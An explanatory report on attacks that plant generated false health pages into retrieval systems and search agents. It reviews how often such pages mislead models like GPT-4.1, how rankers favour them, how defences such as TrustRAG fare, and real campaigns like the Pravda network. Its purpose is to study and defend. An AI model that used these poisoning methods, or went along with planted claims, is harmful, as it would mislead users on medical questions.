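GPT-4.1 answered correctly far more often when given harmful pages that GPT-4o had rewritten or paraphrased than when given the human-written originals. GPT-4o may have softened the claims as it reworded them. The reworded pages had also ranked poorly in the FSAP experiment, so they are a weaker threat in both ranking and answering.

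### How often did a false document succeed?

Some FSAP-InterQ documents did not argue the false position, so a correct answer doesn't always mean that the model resisted a false claim. GPT-4o classified 14.8% of the 2021 documents this way. GPT-4.1 answered correctly 20.5% of the time, only slightly above that share.

The two figures set limits on how often the other 85.2% succeeded. GPT-4.1 failed to give the right answer in 79.5% of cases. If all of these failures came from documents that argued the false position, then such documents succeeded 93% of the time (79.5 / 85.2). If the 14.8% also misled the model every time, the rate for the others was still 76%:

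(79.5 − 14.8) / 85.2 = 75.9%

The true figure is probably close to the higher one, because GPT-4.1 failed with only 1.8% of the helpful documents. This calculation assumes GPT-4o wrote the documents. Bigdeli and colleagues don't name the model that wrote them, but the set includes FSAP-IntraQ, which they did not repeat with DeepSeek.

By the same reasoning, FSAP-IntraQ and Liar documents that argued the false position succeeded about 95% of the time. False documents from all three methods therefore seem about equally convincing. FSAP-InterQ did less damage mainly because it produced fewer of them.

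### Why were the COVID-19 questions harder to corrupt?

Every kind of misleading document did less damage on the 2020 topics, which all concern COVID-19. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that developers paid special attention to the pandemic when training models to resist misinformation, and that the training data also contained many COVID-19 falsehoods. The 2021 topics include duct tape for warts and toothpaste for pimples, which have had much less public attention.

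Part of the gap between 2020 and 2021 comes from the documents. About a third of the FSAP-InterQ documents for 2020 did not argue the false position, roughly twice the share for 2021. But even with the Liar documents, which nearly always argued it in both years, GPT-4.1 answered correctly 19.2% of the time on the 2020 topics and 4.4% on the 2021 topics. With human-written harmful pages, the gap was 33 percentage points.

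GPT-4.1 was about equally accurate on both sets without a document, so higher initial accuracy doesn't explain why it changed its COVID-19 answers less readily when given one. The result fits the researchers' explanation, but they didn't test that explanation. The human-written pages also differ between the sets. Those from 2020 are news articles, which may state a false claim less firmly than a health website does.

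### Does the wording of the question matter?

On the 2021 topics, the wording of the question affected GPT-4.1's accuracy most when it had no document. It was right 92.5% of the time when the question presupposed the right answer and 66.7% when it presupposed the wrong one. With a human-written harmful page, the figures were 50.9% and 32.6%. With an FSAP-InterQ document they were 21.0% and 21.4%, so presupposing the right answer no longer helped. On the 2020 topics, by contrast, the wording made no difference without a document (90.8% for both kinds of question), but it did with an FSAP-IntraQ document (55.0% and 34.7%).

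Amirshahi and colleagues conclude that scores are highest on consistent questions and lowest on inconsistent ones across models and datasets. Their results usually follow this pattern, but there are exceptions. When GPT-5 received rewritten pages on the 2020 topics, it scored 84.0% on consistent questions and 91.2% on inconsistent ones.

The templates also differ in more than their presuppositions. One cites a doctor and asks for an explanation, while the other expresses doubt and asks the model to agree. The doctor's authority or the request for agreement might influence the model's response, and the experiment can't separate these effects from the presupposition's effect.

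### Does an accurate document help?

Adding a helpful, accurate document alongside a harmful one improved answers a great deal but did not undo the damage. For consistent questions on the 2021 topics, GPT-4.1's alignment was 1.7% when it was given only a Liar document. Adding a helpful document raised this to 39.1% when the helpful one came first and 45.0% when it came second. With FSAP-IntraQ documents, alignment rose from 7.4% to 41.1% and 48.8%, respectively. These are all far below the 92.5% GPT-4.1 achieved with no documents, so a chatbot that found one accurate page and one generated page would have done better without searching.

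On the 2020 topics, adding a helpful document raised alignment with FSAP-IntraQ documents from 55% to 68.3% when placed first and to 76.7% when placed second. The paper describes this as a comparison on neutral questions, but the 55% starting figure matches its result for consistent questions.

The researchers conclude that order had little effect, because the confidence intervals mostly overlap. But the helpful document did better when it came second in all three comparisons, by six to eight points. In *MisleadQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) found a larger effect in the opposite direction. They gave six downloadable models multiple-choice questions with one true and one false text. The models chose the false answer 38.1% of the time when the false text came first and 3.9% when the true text came first. Those texts were short factual claims on general subjects, and the models had only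 8 to 32 billion parameters, so the best position for an accurate health page remains unclear.

The weighted pools gave much more extreme results. GPT-4.1 often answered every question correctly when eight of the ten passages were helpful. When eight came from Liar documents, it answered 4.3% of consistent questions correctly on the 2021 topics and 25.0% on the 2020 topics. Rewritten pages did little harm on the 2020 topics even when they made up the majority of passages, and alignment was still 93.8%.

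The researchers always placed the majority first, so these pools don't show whether number or position mattered more. The samples are also small. The published percentages fit 23 questions for 2021 and 16 for 2020, so 4.3% would be one correct answer out of 23.

### Did generated passages really take over the top ten?

In the ranked pool, generated documents supplied more than 90% of the top ten passages. Amirshahi and colleagues attribute this to the documents' ability to rank high, and call retrieval the main weak point of RAG. But they had put all six generated sets into one pool, which gave each question about 50 generated documents and only eight or nine helpful ones. Most of the pool was therefore adversarial before MonoT5 ranked anything:

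| Kind of document | Share of documents, 2020 | Share of top ten passages, 2020 | Share of documents, 2021 | Share of top ten passages, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | 78.7% | 92% | 77.3% | 94% |
| Helpful | 13.1% | 5% | 12.9% | 5% |
| Harmful, human-written | 8.2% | 3% | 9.8% | 2% |

MonoT5 did tend to rank generated text above helpful text. The pool started with six generated documents for every helpful one, and in the top ten results the ratio was 18 or 19 to one, about three times as high. If the pool had held equal numbers of each and the bias had stayed the same, about three-quarters of the top-ten passages from these two groups would have been generated. That would still be a serious problem, but smaller than the headline figure suggests.

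This estimate is rough because it compares documents with passages. If the human-written pages are longer, as seems likely, each supplied more passages, so the ranker favored generated text more strongly than the estimate implies.

GPT-4.1 answered only 13.0% of neutral questions correctly from the 2021 pool and 24.9% from the 2020 pool. Helpful passages made up 5% of the top ten, an average of one for every two questions, so at least half of the prompts contained none. The test mostly measures what a model does when it has almost no accurate evidence. Generating pages is cheap, so an attacker could publish 50 on one question, but this would be a much larger campaign than planting a single page.

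### Are newer models harder to mislead?

Models from 2026 still have this weakness, though the best of them handle mixed evidence much better. The studies below used texts other than the FSAP documents, so they test the same weakness but do not repeat the original experiment.

The closest study is *MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026), which tested 11 model configurations, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 10,932 multiple-choice medical questions. Adding one false sentence supporting a wrong option changed 51.5% of previously correct answers to incorrect ones. The figure was 36.1% for GPT-5.4 with medium reasoning and 65.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro with high reasoning.

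In a second test, the prompt contained a true sentence for the right option and a false one for every other option. The average fell to 18.7%, with GPT-5.4 at 4.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 8.0%. GPT-4.1 had done far worse with one accurate and one generated page. The improvement may come partly from the simpler task, since a sentence is easier to weigh than a whole article.

How often a false claim changed a correct answer depended heavily on the claim's apparent source. False sentences that seemed to come from a guideline or another medical authority changed 69.5% of correct answers, and plain statements changed 65.2%. Claims that came from the patient changed only 18.5%. FSAP's examples are pages that assessors found credible, so documents that imitate them are probably closer to the first two kinds.

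Zhou and colleagues also measured harm, which the alignment rate doesn't capture. A panel of clinicians, clinical students and researchers reviewed 89 cases and found that 34 of the answers (38%) were wrong, relied on the false claim and could seriously harm a patient. Both reviewers reached that verdict in only 20% of the cases.

A false claim may not need supporting arguments to mislead a model. Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) used 8,627 of the same questions in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*. GPT-5.4 chose the false option 21% of the time after a fabricated medical claim and 49% after a sentence that only named that option as correct. However, unlike a web page, a sentence placed directly after the answer options may look like a hint from whoever set the question.

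Users would often have no way to notice the influence. In a subset of 1,153 questions, 87% of GPT-5.4's replies did not mention the bare assertion, and 61% of those replies gave the false answer.

### Does searching again help?

A search agent is a language model that can choose what to search for, read the results and search again before it answers. Checking more sources should make an agent harder to mislead. However, *SafeSearch* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) points out that agents read whatever the open web returns, whereas RAG systems usually draw on a fixed collection that developers can inspect.

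Dong and colleagues added one unreliable page to real search results and tested 17 models on 300 cases covering misinformation, hidden advertising and three other risks. GPT-4.1-mini gave the unsafe answer in 90.5% of cases when the system searched for the user's question. The rate fell to 77.8% when the model could choose up to three searches, and to 57.4% in a "deep research" design, which breaks a question into parts and searches for each.

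The number of searches explained much of the difference. GPT-4.1-mini gave the unsafe answer 74.3% of the time when it was allowed up to nine searches, but 36.7% of the time when it was forced to use all nine. Some models did far better, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate, 4.6%, when it could choose its own searches. Misinformation was the most damaging of the five risks overall. All the rates depend on the choice of cases, since the researchers kept only those that had already fooled a small model.

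*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that one false document was often enough to mislead agents that write long reports. Without planted documents, two open systems, each tested with three different models, never reached the false conclusions the researchers had chosen. With one planted document, 54.7% of their reports endorsed the false conclusion, and more documents raised that share only a little. Google's Gemini Deep Research endorsed the false conclusion in 27% of reports with one planted document and 54% with three.

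The position of the planted documents in the search results had little effect on the open systems. They adopted the false conclusion in 66.2% of reports when the planted documents were at the front of the list and 64.5% when they were at the back. If this holds for other agents, an attacker only needs to get a generated page into the results that an agent reads, and would gain little by ranking it above every helpful page.

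Timing mattered much more. Adoption was 40.5% when the false material arrived before the research began and 85.5% when it arrived just before the final report, too late for further searches to contradict it.

Gemini Deep Research gave some weight to the authority of sources. It adopted the false conclusion in 54% of reports when the documents named a high-authority institution and in 8% when they named a low-authority one. Weighing authority helps only if the authority is real, and the institutions in the experiment were part of the generated text.

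Agents may also stop searching once they find a direct answer. *DRNOISE* (2026) tested this with 100 questions about invented business records, where an agent had to combine several records to find the correct answer. Adding one page that plainly stated a false answer cut GPT-5.4's accuracy from 81.7% to 15.7% and Gemini 3.5 Flash's from 96.3% to 26.0%. GPT-5.4's average number of searches also fell from 7.1 to 4.5.

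Health questions are usually easier than this because accurate pages state the answer directly. When the researchers replaced some of the records with a report that stated the true answer, GPT-5.4 got 63 of 100 questions right with the false page present, up from 12. The false page still changed 36% of the answers that GPT-5.4 got right without it.

### What do public chatbots do?

In all these experiments, researchers planted the false text, so the results don't show how often chatbots retrieve such pages in ordinary use. Dong and colleagues also judged that 4.3% of 8,933 top-ranked pages in unaltered search results came from content farms or similar low-quality sites. They asked a small model 1,000 health questions with and without search. With search, the model changed its yes-or-no answer to 46 questions, often towards accepting a risky or unproven treatment.

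NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, asked popular chatbots about false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Huo (2026) reports in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. Well-known propaganda may be easier to reject than an obscure health claim, just as answers to the COVID-19 questions were harder to corrupt than answers to those about warts and pimples.

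According to Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots* (2026), researchers asked six chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude, common questions about Alzheimer's disease, autism and cerebral palsy. The chatbots directed users to potentially misleading information from private medical providers. The study did not involve planted documents.

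## What limits the attack in practice, and which defences work?

Before a false page can mislead anyone, someone has to write it, usually with a language model that may refuse. A search engine then has to index the page and rank it above competing pages. If a chatbot retrieves the page, the chatbot also has to accept its claims. The FSAP experiment tested little of this, because Bigdeli and colleagues placed the generated documents directly in small pools.

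### Will a language model write the page?

Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests and publish some test results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a model from September, reports how often the model responded to clearly harmful requests without helping. The requests cover 16 policy areas in seven languages. Anthropic ran the test through its API, the interface for software developers, without a system prompt, and in its own app, claude.ai, with one. A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that an app gives a model before the user's message.

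| Model | API, no system prompt | claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% |

Fable 5.1's failure rate was 0.5% in the app, compared with 5.3% through the API. The system prompt only slightly increased refusals of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, from none through the API to 0.34% in the app. The test left out Anthropic's other safeguards, such as its monitoring of live conversations, which may stop some of the remaining failures.

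These averages don't measure how often the model would refuse to write a false health page. For example, most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 on the API came from requests about illegal drugs.

Anthropic's test of influence operations is closer to the subject. It consists of ten conversations for each of 16 scenarios. In each conversation, a simulated user gradually reveals an intention to deceive, and partial help counts as a failure. In one case, the model helped with the legitimate messages for a social-media campaign but declined to plan coordinated posts or invent histories for the accounts. In July, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 gave fewer failed and borderline responses than Opus 4.8 in a new test on election integrity.

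Refusals are generally less reliable when a request's harmful purpose isn't obvious, and an article in favour of a treatment can look like ordinary health writing.

The FSAP study reports little about refusals. GPT-4o can't have refused often, since nearly all its Liar documents argued the false position. For the DeepSeek documents that didn't, Bigdeli and colleagues don't report whether the model refused, gave the correct advice or avoided taking a position.

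Open-weight models, which anyone can download, lack most of the protections a developer can put around a hosted model. The developer can't add a system prompt, monitor conversations, ban an account or withdraw the model from people who already have a copy. The only protection left is what the model learned in training, which can be weak, as it was for Mistral 7B in the repeat of the HateBench test.

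The DeepSeek model in the FSAP experiment is small enough to run on a single powerful computer, yet its documents ranked about as high as GPT-4o's. Refusals by the leading hosted models can therefore inconvenience attackers and expose careless ones, but can't prevent the attack.

### Getting the page into a search engine

The attacker next has to put the page on a website and get a search engine to index it. Search engines try to stop spam at this point. Google, for example, uses automated systems and, when needed, human reviewers to find violations of its spam policies. It can rank an offending site lower or leave it out of the results.

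Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) introduced the three policies that bear most on generated pages:

- Scaled content abuse means producing many pages mainly to manipulate rankings and not to help users.
- Expired domain abuse means buying a lapsed web address and using its old reputation to promote content of little value. One of Google's examples is a site that sells medical products at the former address of a medical charity.
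- Site reputation abuse means placing outside content on an established site mainly because it will rank better there. Google's examples include a medical site that hosts an advertising page about casinos.

Reputation matters because Google generally presumes that a new page is as good as the rest of its site. A page about burns therefore has an advantage on a hospital's website that the same text wouldn't have on an unknown one. The rankers in the FSAP experiment had no information about site reputation.

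Google enforces its site reputation policy differently depending on where the searcher is. Outside the European Economic Area, Google can penalise the pages after a human review. Within the area, it may instead treat them as separate from the main site and let them rank on their own merits.

None of these three policies depends on whether a page is true. Google also allows AI-written text unless people use it to produce many pages that add no value. A single false article about ice and burns might not count as scaled content abuse, but fifty articles on the same question would fit the definition much better. The ranked-pool test of GPT-4.1 used roughly that many generated documents per topic.

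Google's spam policies also cover attempts to manipulate AI answers, including AI Overviews, the generated summaries at the top of its search results. According to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode*, Google clarified this on 15 May 2026 without adding new rules. *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* (Southern, 2026) cites a Cornell Tech paper on why the policy is hard to enforce at the source.

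Some evidence suggests that enforcement has an effect, but it concerns marketing. *Reports Indicate Google's Spam Update Focused On SEO AI Content* (Montti, 2026) describes reports that a recent update targeted mass-produced AI pages. *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds* (Rijo, 2026) covers an analysis of lists in which a company ranks its own product first. AI Overviews now cite such lists 38% less, and 83% of the AI answers that use one don't mention the company that published it. These figures are weak evidence of how often Google would catch a false health page, which promotes no brand and may be the only one on its site.

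### Competing with accurate pages

Once a search engine has indexed the page, the page competes with everything else on the subject. The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues shows how much this competition matters. They made a medium and a large expansion of Natural Questions and of four other collections by adding correct texts to each.

The table shows how often two attacks produced the attacker's answer. Unlike PoisonedRAG, CorruptRAG-AK is designed to get the greatest effect from each planted text.

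| Collection | PoisonedRAG, original | PoisonedRAG, medium | PoisonedRAG, large | CorruptRAG-AK, original | CorruptRAG-AK, medium | CorruptRAG-AK, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 62% | 11% | 3% | 88% | 50% | 20% |
| HotpotQA | 81% | 20% | 5% | 99% | 47% | 12% |
| MS MARCO | 81% | 30% | 8% | 96% | 66% | 44% |
| BoolQ | 65% | 35% | 11% | 91% | 48% | 18% |
| SQuAD | 91% | 21% | 4% | 96% | 65% | 33% |

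Adding accurate texts made both attacks less successful on every collection, without any filter, partly by pushing the planted texts out of the top five results. On Natural Questions, the large expansion lowered the retrieval score for PoisonedRAG's texts from 0.96 to 0.19, where 1 is perfect retrieval. The score for CorruptRAG-AK's texts fell about as far, from 0.95 to 0.17, but that attack still succeeded on 20% of questions, compared with 3% for PoisonedRAG, evidently because the few texts that were retrieved did more damage.

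Retrieving more texts per question didn't help most attacks in the expanded collections. The system found more of the planted texts, but also enough correct ones to resist them. CorruptRAG-AK was one of two exceptions.

The same defence may be weaker against FSAP. Zhang and colleagues added correct texts that closely matched the questions, whereas the helpful pages in the FSAP pools were ordinary web pages, which usually ranked below the generated ones. Accurate pages probably protect best when they answer the exact question people ask. A health service may do more good with a short page on whether to put ice on a burn than with a long first-aid guide that mentions it. The short page also helps a chatbot that retrieves both helpful and harmful pages, as *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* found for helpful documents in general.

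### Can a ranker take correctness into account?

A search system can also rank pages by the position they take. The best system in the 2021 TREC track did this using answers that people supplied. Its compatibility with the harmful ordering was about three-quarters lower than that of an ordinary neural re-ranker from the same group, and it matched the helpful ordering better.

This approach should also work on a well-written false page, because clear writing makes its position easier to recognise. Bigdeli and colleagues tested FSAP only on four rankers that had no information about the right answer, so the high MHDRs don't apply to a system of this kind.

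The difficulty is finding the right answer. A search engine could have people check common medical questions in advance, but not every question. A language model could answer the rest. Without any documents, GPT-4.1 correctly answered 24 of the 27 neutral questions from 2021. A ranker that relied on those answers would demote false pages on 24 topics, but might demote accurate pages on the other three. The model would also be least reliable on new treatments, where searchers most need good pages.

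Another option is to rank pages by source, as Google partly does through site reputation. Several research systems reorder or weight documents by the estimated reliability of their sources. Kumar and Sahaym built source trust into a filter but claim no success for it, because the source labels in their test data were enough on their own to identify the planted texts. Their study also excludes fluent falsehoods from legitimate sources, which are the kind of page a source-based ranker would handle worst.

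An attacker can name any institution in the text, so information about a source has to come from outside the page. A ranker that checks who runs the website is harder to manipulate than a model that relies on the author's credentials as stated in the text.

### Filtering passages and combining answers

A RAG system that has retrieved a false page can still keep it out of the answer. Zhang and colleagues tested seven defences, including these six:

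- A perplexity filter removes text that a language model finds hard to predict.
- Paraphrasing rewords the user's question, so that text tailored to the original wording no longer matches it as well.
- InstructRAG has the model explain how the documents lead to its answer.
- AstuteRAG has the model combine the documents with what it already knows.
- RobustRAG gets a separate answer from each passage and then combines them, which limits the influence of any one passage.
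- TrustRAG looks for groups of suspiciously similar passages and removes them, then has the model compare the rest with its own knowledge.

The table gives the results on the original Natural Questions collection, with GPT-4o-mini as the answering model.

| Defence | PoisonedRAG succeeds | Correct answers | CorruptRAG-AK succeeds | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 27% | 88% | 4% |
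| Paraphrasing | 62% | 25% | 83% | 4% |
| Perplexity filter | 60% | 27% | 89% | 4% |
| AstuteRAG | 58% | 39% | 69% | 23% |
| InstructRAG | 57% | 39% | 62% | 37% |
| RobustRAG | 31% | 43% | 26% | 46% |
| TrustRAG | 5% | 68% | 4% | 70% |

TrustRAG was by far the best defence and the only one that gave correct answers to more than half of the questions. The perplexity filter did not help, as expected, because both attacks use text written by a language model.

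RobustRAG stopped at least half of the successful attacks but often failed to find the right answer. It combines separate answers, which works when most passages are good. If eight of ten passages advise against ice on burns and two recommend it, the two have little influence. But for most questions in this collection, the top five results contain only one correct text, which isn't enough to outvote several false ones. The method would also have worked poorly in the ranked-pool test, where more than nine in ten passages came from generated documents.

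The defences reduce accuracy even when there is no attack. Phantom, one of the 13 attacks in the benchmark, failed because the system retrieved none of its planted texts. The system answered 99% of those questions correctly with no defence, 84% with RobustRAG and 82% with TrustRAG. RobustRAG declined to answer 14% of the questions.

All ten answering models in the benchmark were vulnerable, but Claude resisted the attacks markedly better than the others. Searching less can also help a system avoid some false documents, and attacks were much less successful against designs that search only when the model seems to need help. This approach might prevent a good deal of harm on questions like those in the FSAP study, which GPT-4.1 mostly answers correctly by itself, but it would work poorly for recent news.

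### Did the defences face realistic text?

TrustRAG's result looks very good, but the planted texts in the benchmark contained a copy of the target question. Kumar and Sahaym's audit of 21 published evaluations, which includes this benchmark, shows that few of them used natural text:

| Planted text | Evaluations |
|---|---|
| Contains the target question word for word | 8 |
| Stands out by its length or by repeating a passage | 5 |
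| Consists of words chosen with a model's gradients | 1 |
| Is an accurate passage that a language model rewrote | 1 |
| Kumar and Sahaym could not determine the construction | 6 |

TrustRAG's evaluation is in the first row. Its paper describes a setting without the copied question, but the published code includes it. RobustRAG's evaluation is in the second row because its designers repeated each GPT-4 passage five to ten times.

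None of the 21 evaluations used FSAP's documents. The rewritten passages used to test the defence RAGuard-ZKIP come closest to fluent false documents, and that evaluation covers between 33 and 190 questions per dataset. FilterRAG is one of the six unclear cases. Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues (2025) report in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that it brings performance close to that of a system under no attack, but they tested it on PoisonedRAG, and it isn't clear whether the texts included the copied question.

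When Kumar and Sahaym deleted the copied question from PoisonedRAG's texts, the system still retrieved 93% of them, and the share that the RAGuard filter missed rose from 19.1% to 76.3%. (This RAGuard is a different system from RAGuard-ZKIP.) In a test on medical texts, they removed a difference in length between the planted and clean documents. The first stage of TrustRAG caught every planted text before the change and missed 82.7% afterwards. That result covers only the filtering stage, so the full TrustRAG system may do better.

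The perplexity filter can look effective on the wrong test data. It missed all of PoisonedRAG's original passages on Natural Questions, with or without the copied question, but only 6.2% of the medical texts that Kumar and Sahaym generated from the same template.

A filter that relies on such features would probably miss many of FSAP's documents. A filter that looks for groups of similar passages might catch a campaign of many pages, but not a page planted on its own.

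Newer tests are more demanding. *Cordon-MAS* (2026) compares a new defence with RobustRAG and TrustRAG. It plants one document per question, optimised by the attacker to survive retrieval, and counts an attack as successful only if the answer endorses the false claim. But most of its results use 50 questions per collection, which gives a success rate near 50% a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so only large differences between defences would be convincing.

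### Defences can cause errors of their own

A filter that removes accurate pages may leave the model with worse evidence than before. Twelve of the 21 evaluations give no false-positive rate for the filter as its designers would use it. Kumar and Sahaym measured several on four collections of general, medical, financial and legal documents:

| Filter | Clean documents removed |
|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.3% |
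| RAGDefender, which looks for clusters of similar texts | 5.7% |
| RAGuard | 9.8% |
| TrustRAG, first stage | 24.4% |
| A filter that removes documents that contradict others | 42.0% |

At TrustRAG's rate, a search that returned ten honest pages would lose two or three of them. The last filter keeps the largest set of documents that agree with each other. If an attacker has planted many false pages on a question, that set may be the false one.

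Defences are usually judged by how much they reduce the attack's success rate, which hides any new failures they cause. Suppose an attack succeeds on 40 of 100 questions without a defence and on 20 with one. The defence may have prevented 20 failures and caused none, or prevented 25 and caused five. Only a question-by-question comparison can distinguish these cases, so Dahal and Xiong ran each question four times, with and without planted text and with and without the defence. On HotpotQA and Natural Questions, they found that existing defences prevented some attacks but also led the model to give the attacker's answer where it had not done so before. Which defence performed best depended on how they counted a success.

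An evaluation of a defence for a health chatbot should also count correct answers, because a system that answers "I don't know" to every question about burns would reduce the attack's success rate to zero.

### Planted pages in search results and chatbots

Journalists and researchers have documented false pages that got past all these obstacles. In most cases, nobody outside the operation knows how the text was written, and none is a known case of few-shot generation.

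The clearest example is a test by Thomas Germain, a BBC journalist, in early 2026. According to an extract in Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data*, Germain spent 20 minutes writing a page about which technology journalists are best at eating hot dogs, and published it on a personal website. The page ranked Germain first and cited a championship that doesn't exist. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and AI Overviews were repeating its claims, sometimes with a warning that they might be a joke, but Claude did not present them as true. The OECD's *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* (2026) records the test in a database of AI incidents.

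Germain wrote the page personally, so this kind of attack doesn't require a language model. The test was also easier because there was no accurate page on the subject, whereas a false claim about a well-known treatment would face far more competition. But the same trick already has commercial uses. According to Futurism, a search consultant told the BBC that anyone can publish a product ranking with their own brand at the top. AI Overviews have since begun to cite such lists less.

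The largest known operation is the Pravda network, a group of websites that spread pro-Kremlin claims. Sadeghi, who led NewsGuard's research on it, cites an estimate of 182 web domains and about 3.6 million articles a year. In March 2025 NewsGuard published a test of ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the network. The chatbots repeated the false claims in 33% of cases, according to heise online's *Poisoning training data*. NewsGuard called the tactic "LLM grooming", meaning that the sites publish mainly for language models rather than people.

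Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) explains that the Pravda network republishes material from Russian state media and similar sources and writes nothing original. Its articles are therefore not new documents in FSAP's sense.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much smaller effect. They collected 416 answers by putting 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, four times each from Manchester and Bern. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Gemini had the highest rate, at 13.5%. Pravda sites were cited in 34 answers (8%), nearly all of them from Copilot, and only four of the 34 used the link to support the false claim.

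They criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts, for using obscure ones, and for grouping answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. Their own study is small, though. It took place on a single day, and all 416 answers came from the same 13 prompts, so different prompts could have changed the 5% considerably.

The two studies agree more closely on when chatbots cite such sites. Almost all of the 34 citations came from prompts about narrow claims that closely matched Pravda's stories and that reliable media had hardly covered. Alyukov and colleagues attribute the citations to data voids, subjects on which a search finds few good sources, and see little evidence of successful grooming. But they accept that someone could create a data void on purpose. The two explanations may overlap, because an operation that publishes millions of articles will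 fill many voids whether or not it aims at them.

*Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an investigation of chatbots that surface Russian state media, cites earlier evidence that hostile states may be targeting data voids. Lawfare reports that stories from Storm-1516, a Russian propaganda operation, spread across so many fringe sites that they eventually appear in search results and AI summaries. These findings fit those of Zhang and colleagues, whose attacks worked best where few correct texts competed with the planted ones. In health, the questions most at risk would be about obscure remedies and new rumours that no medical organisation has addressed.

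Language models already write large numbers of pages for the public web. By March 2026, NewsGuard had identified more than 3,000 AI-generated news and information sites, according to Sadeghi. The figure doesn't show how many of their articles are false, how many reach readers through search, or whether the operators gave their models examples, instructions or existing articles to rewrite.
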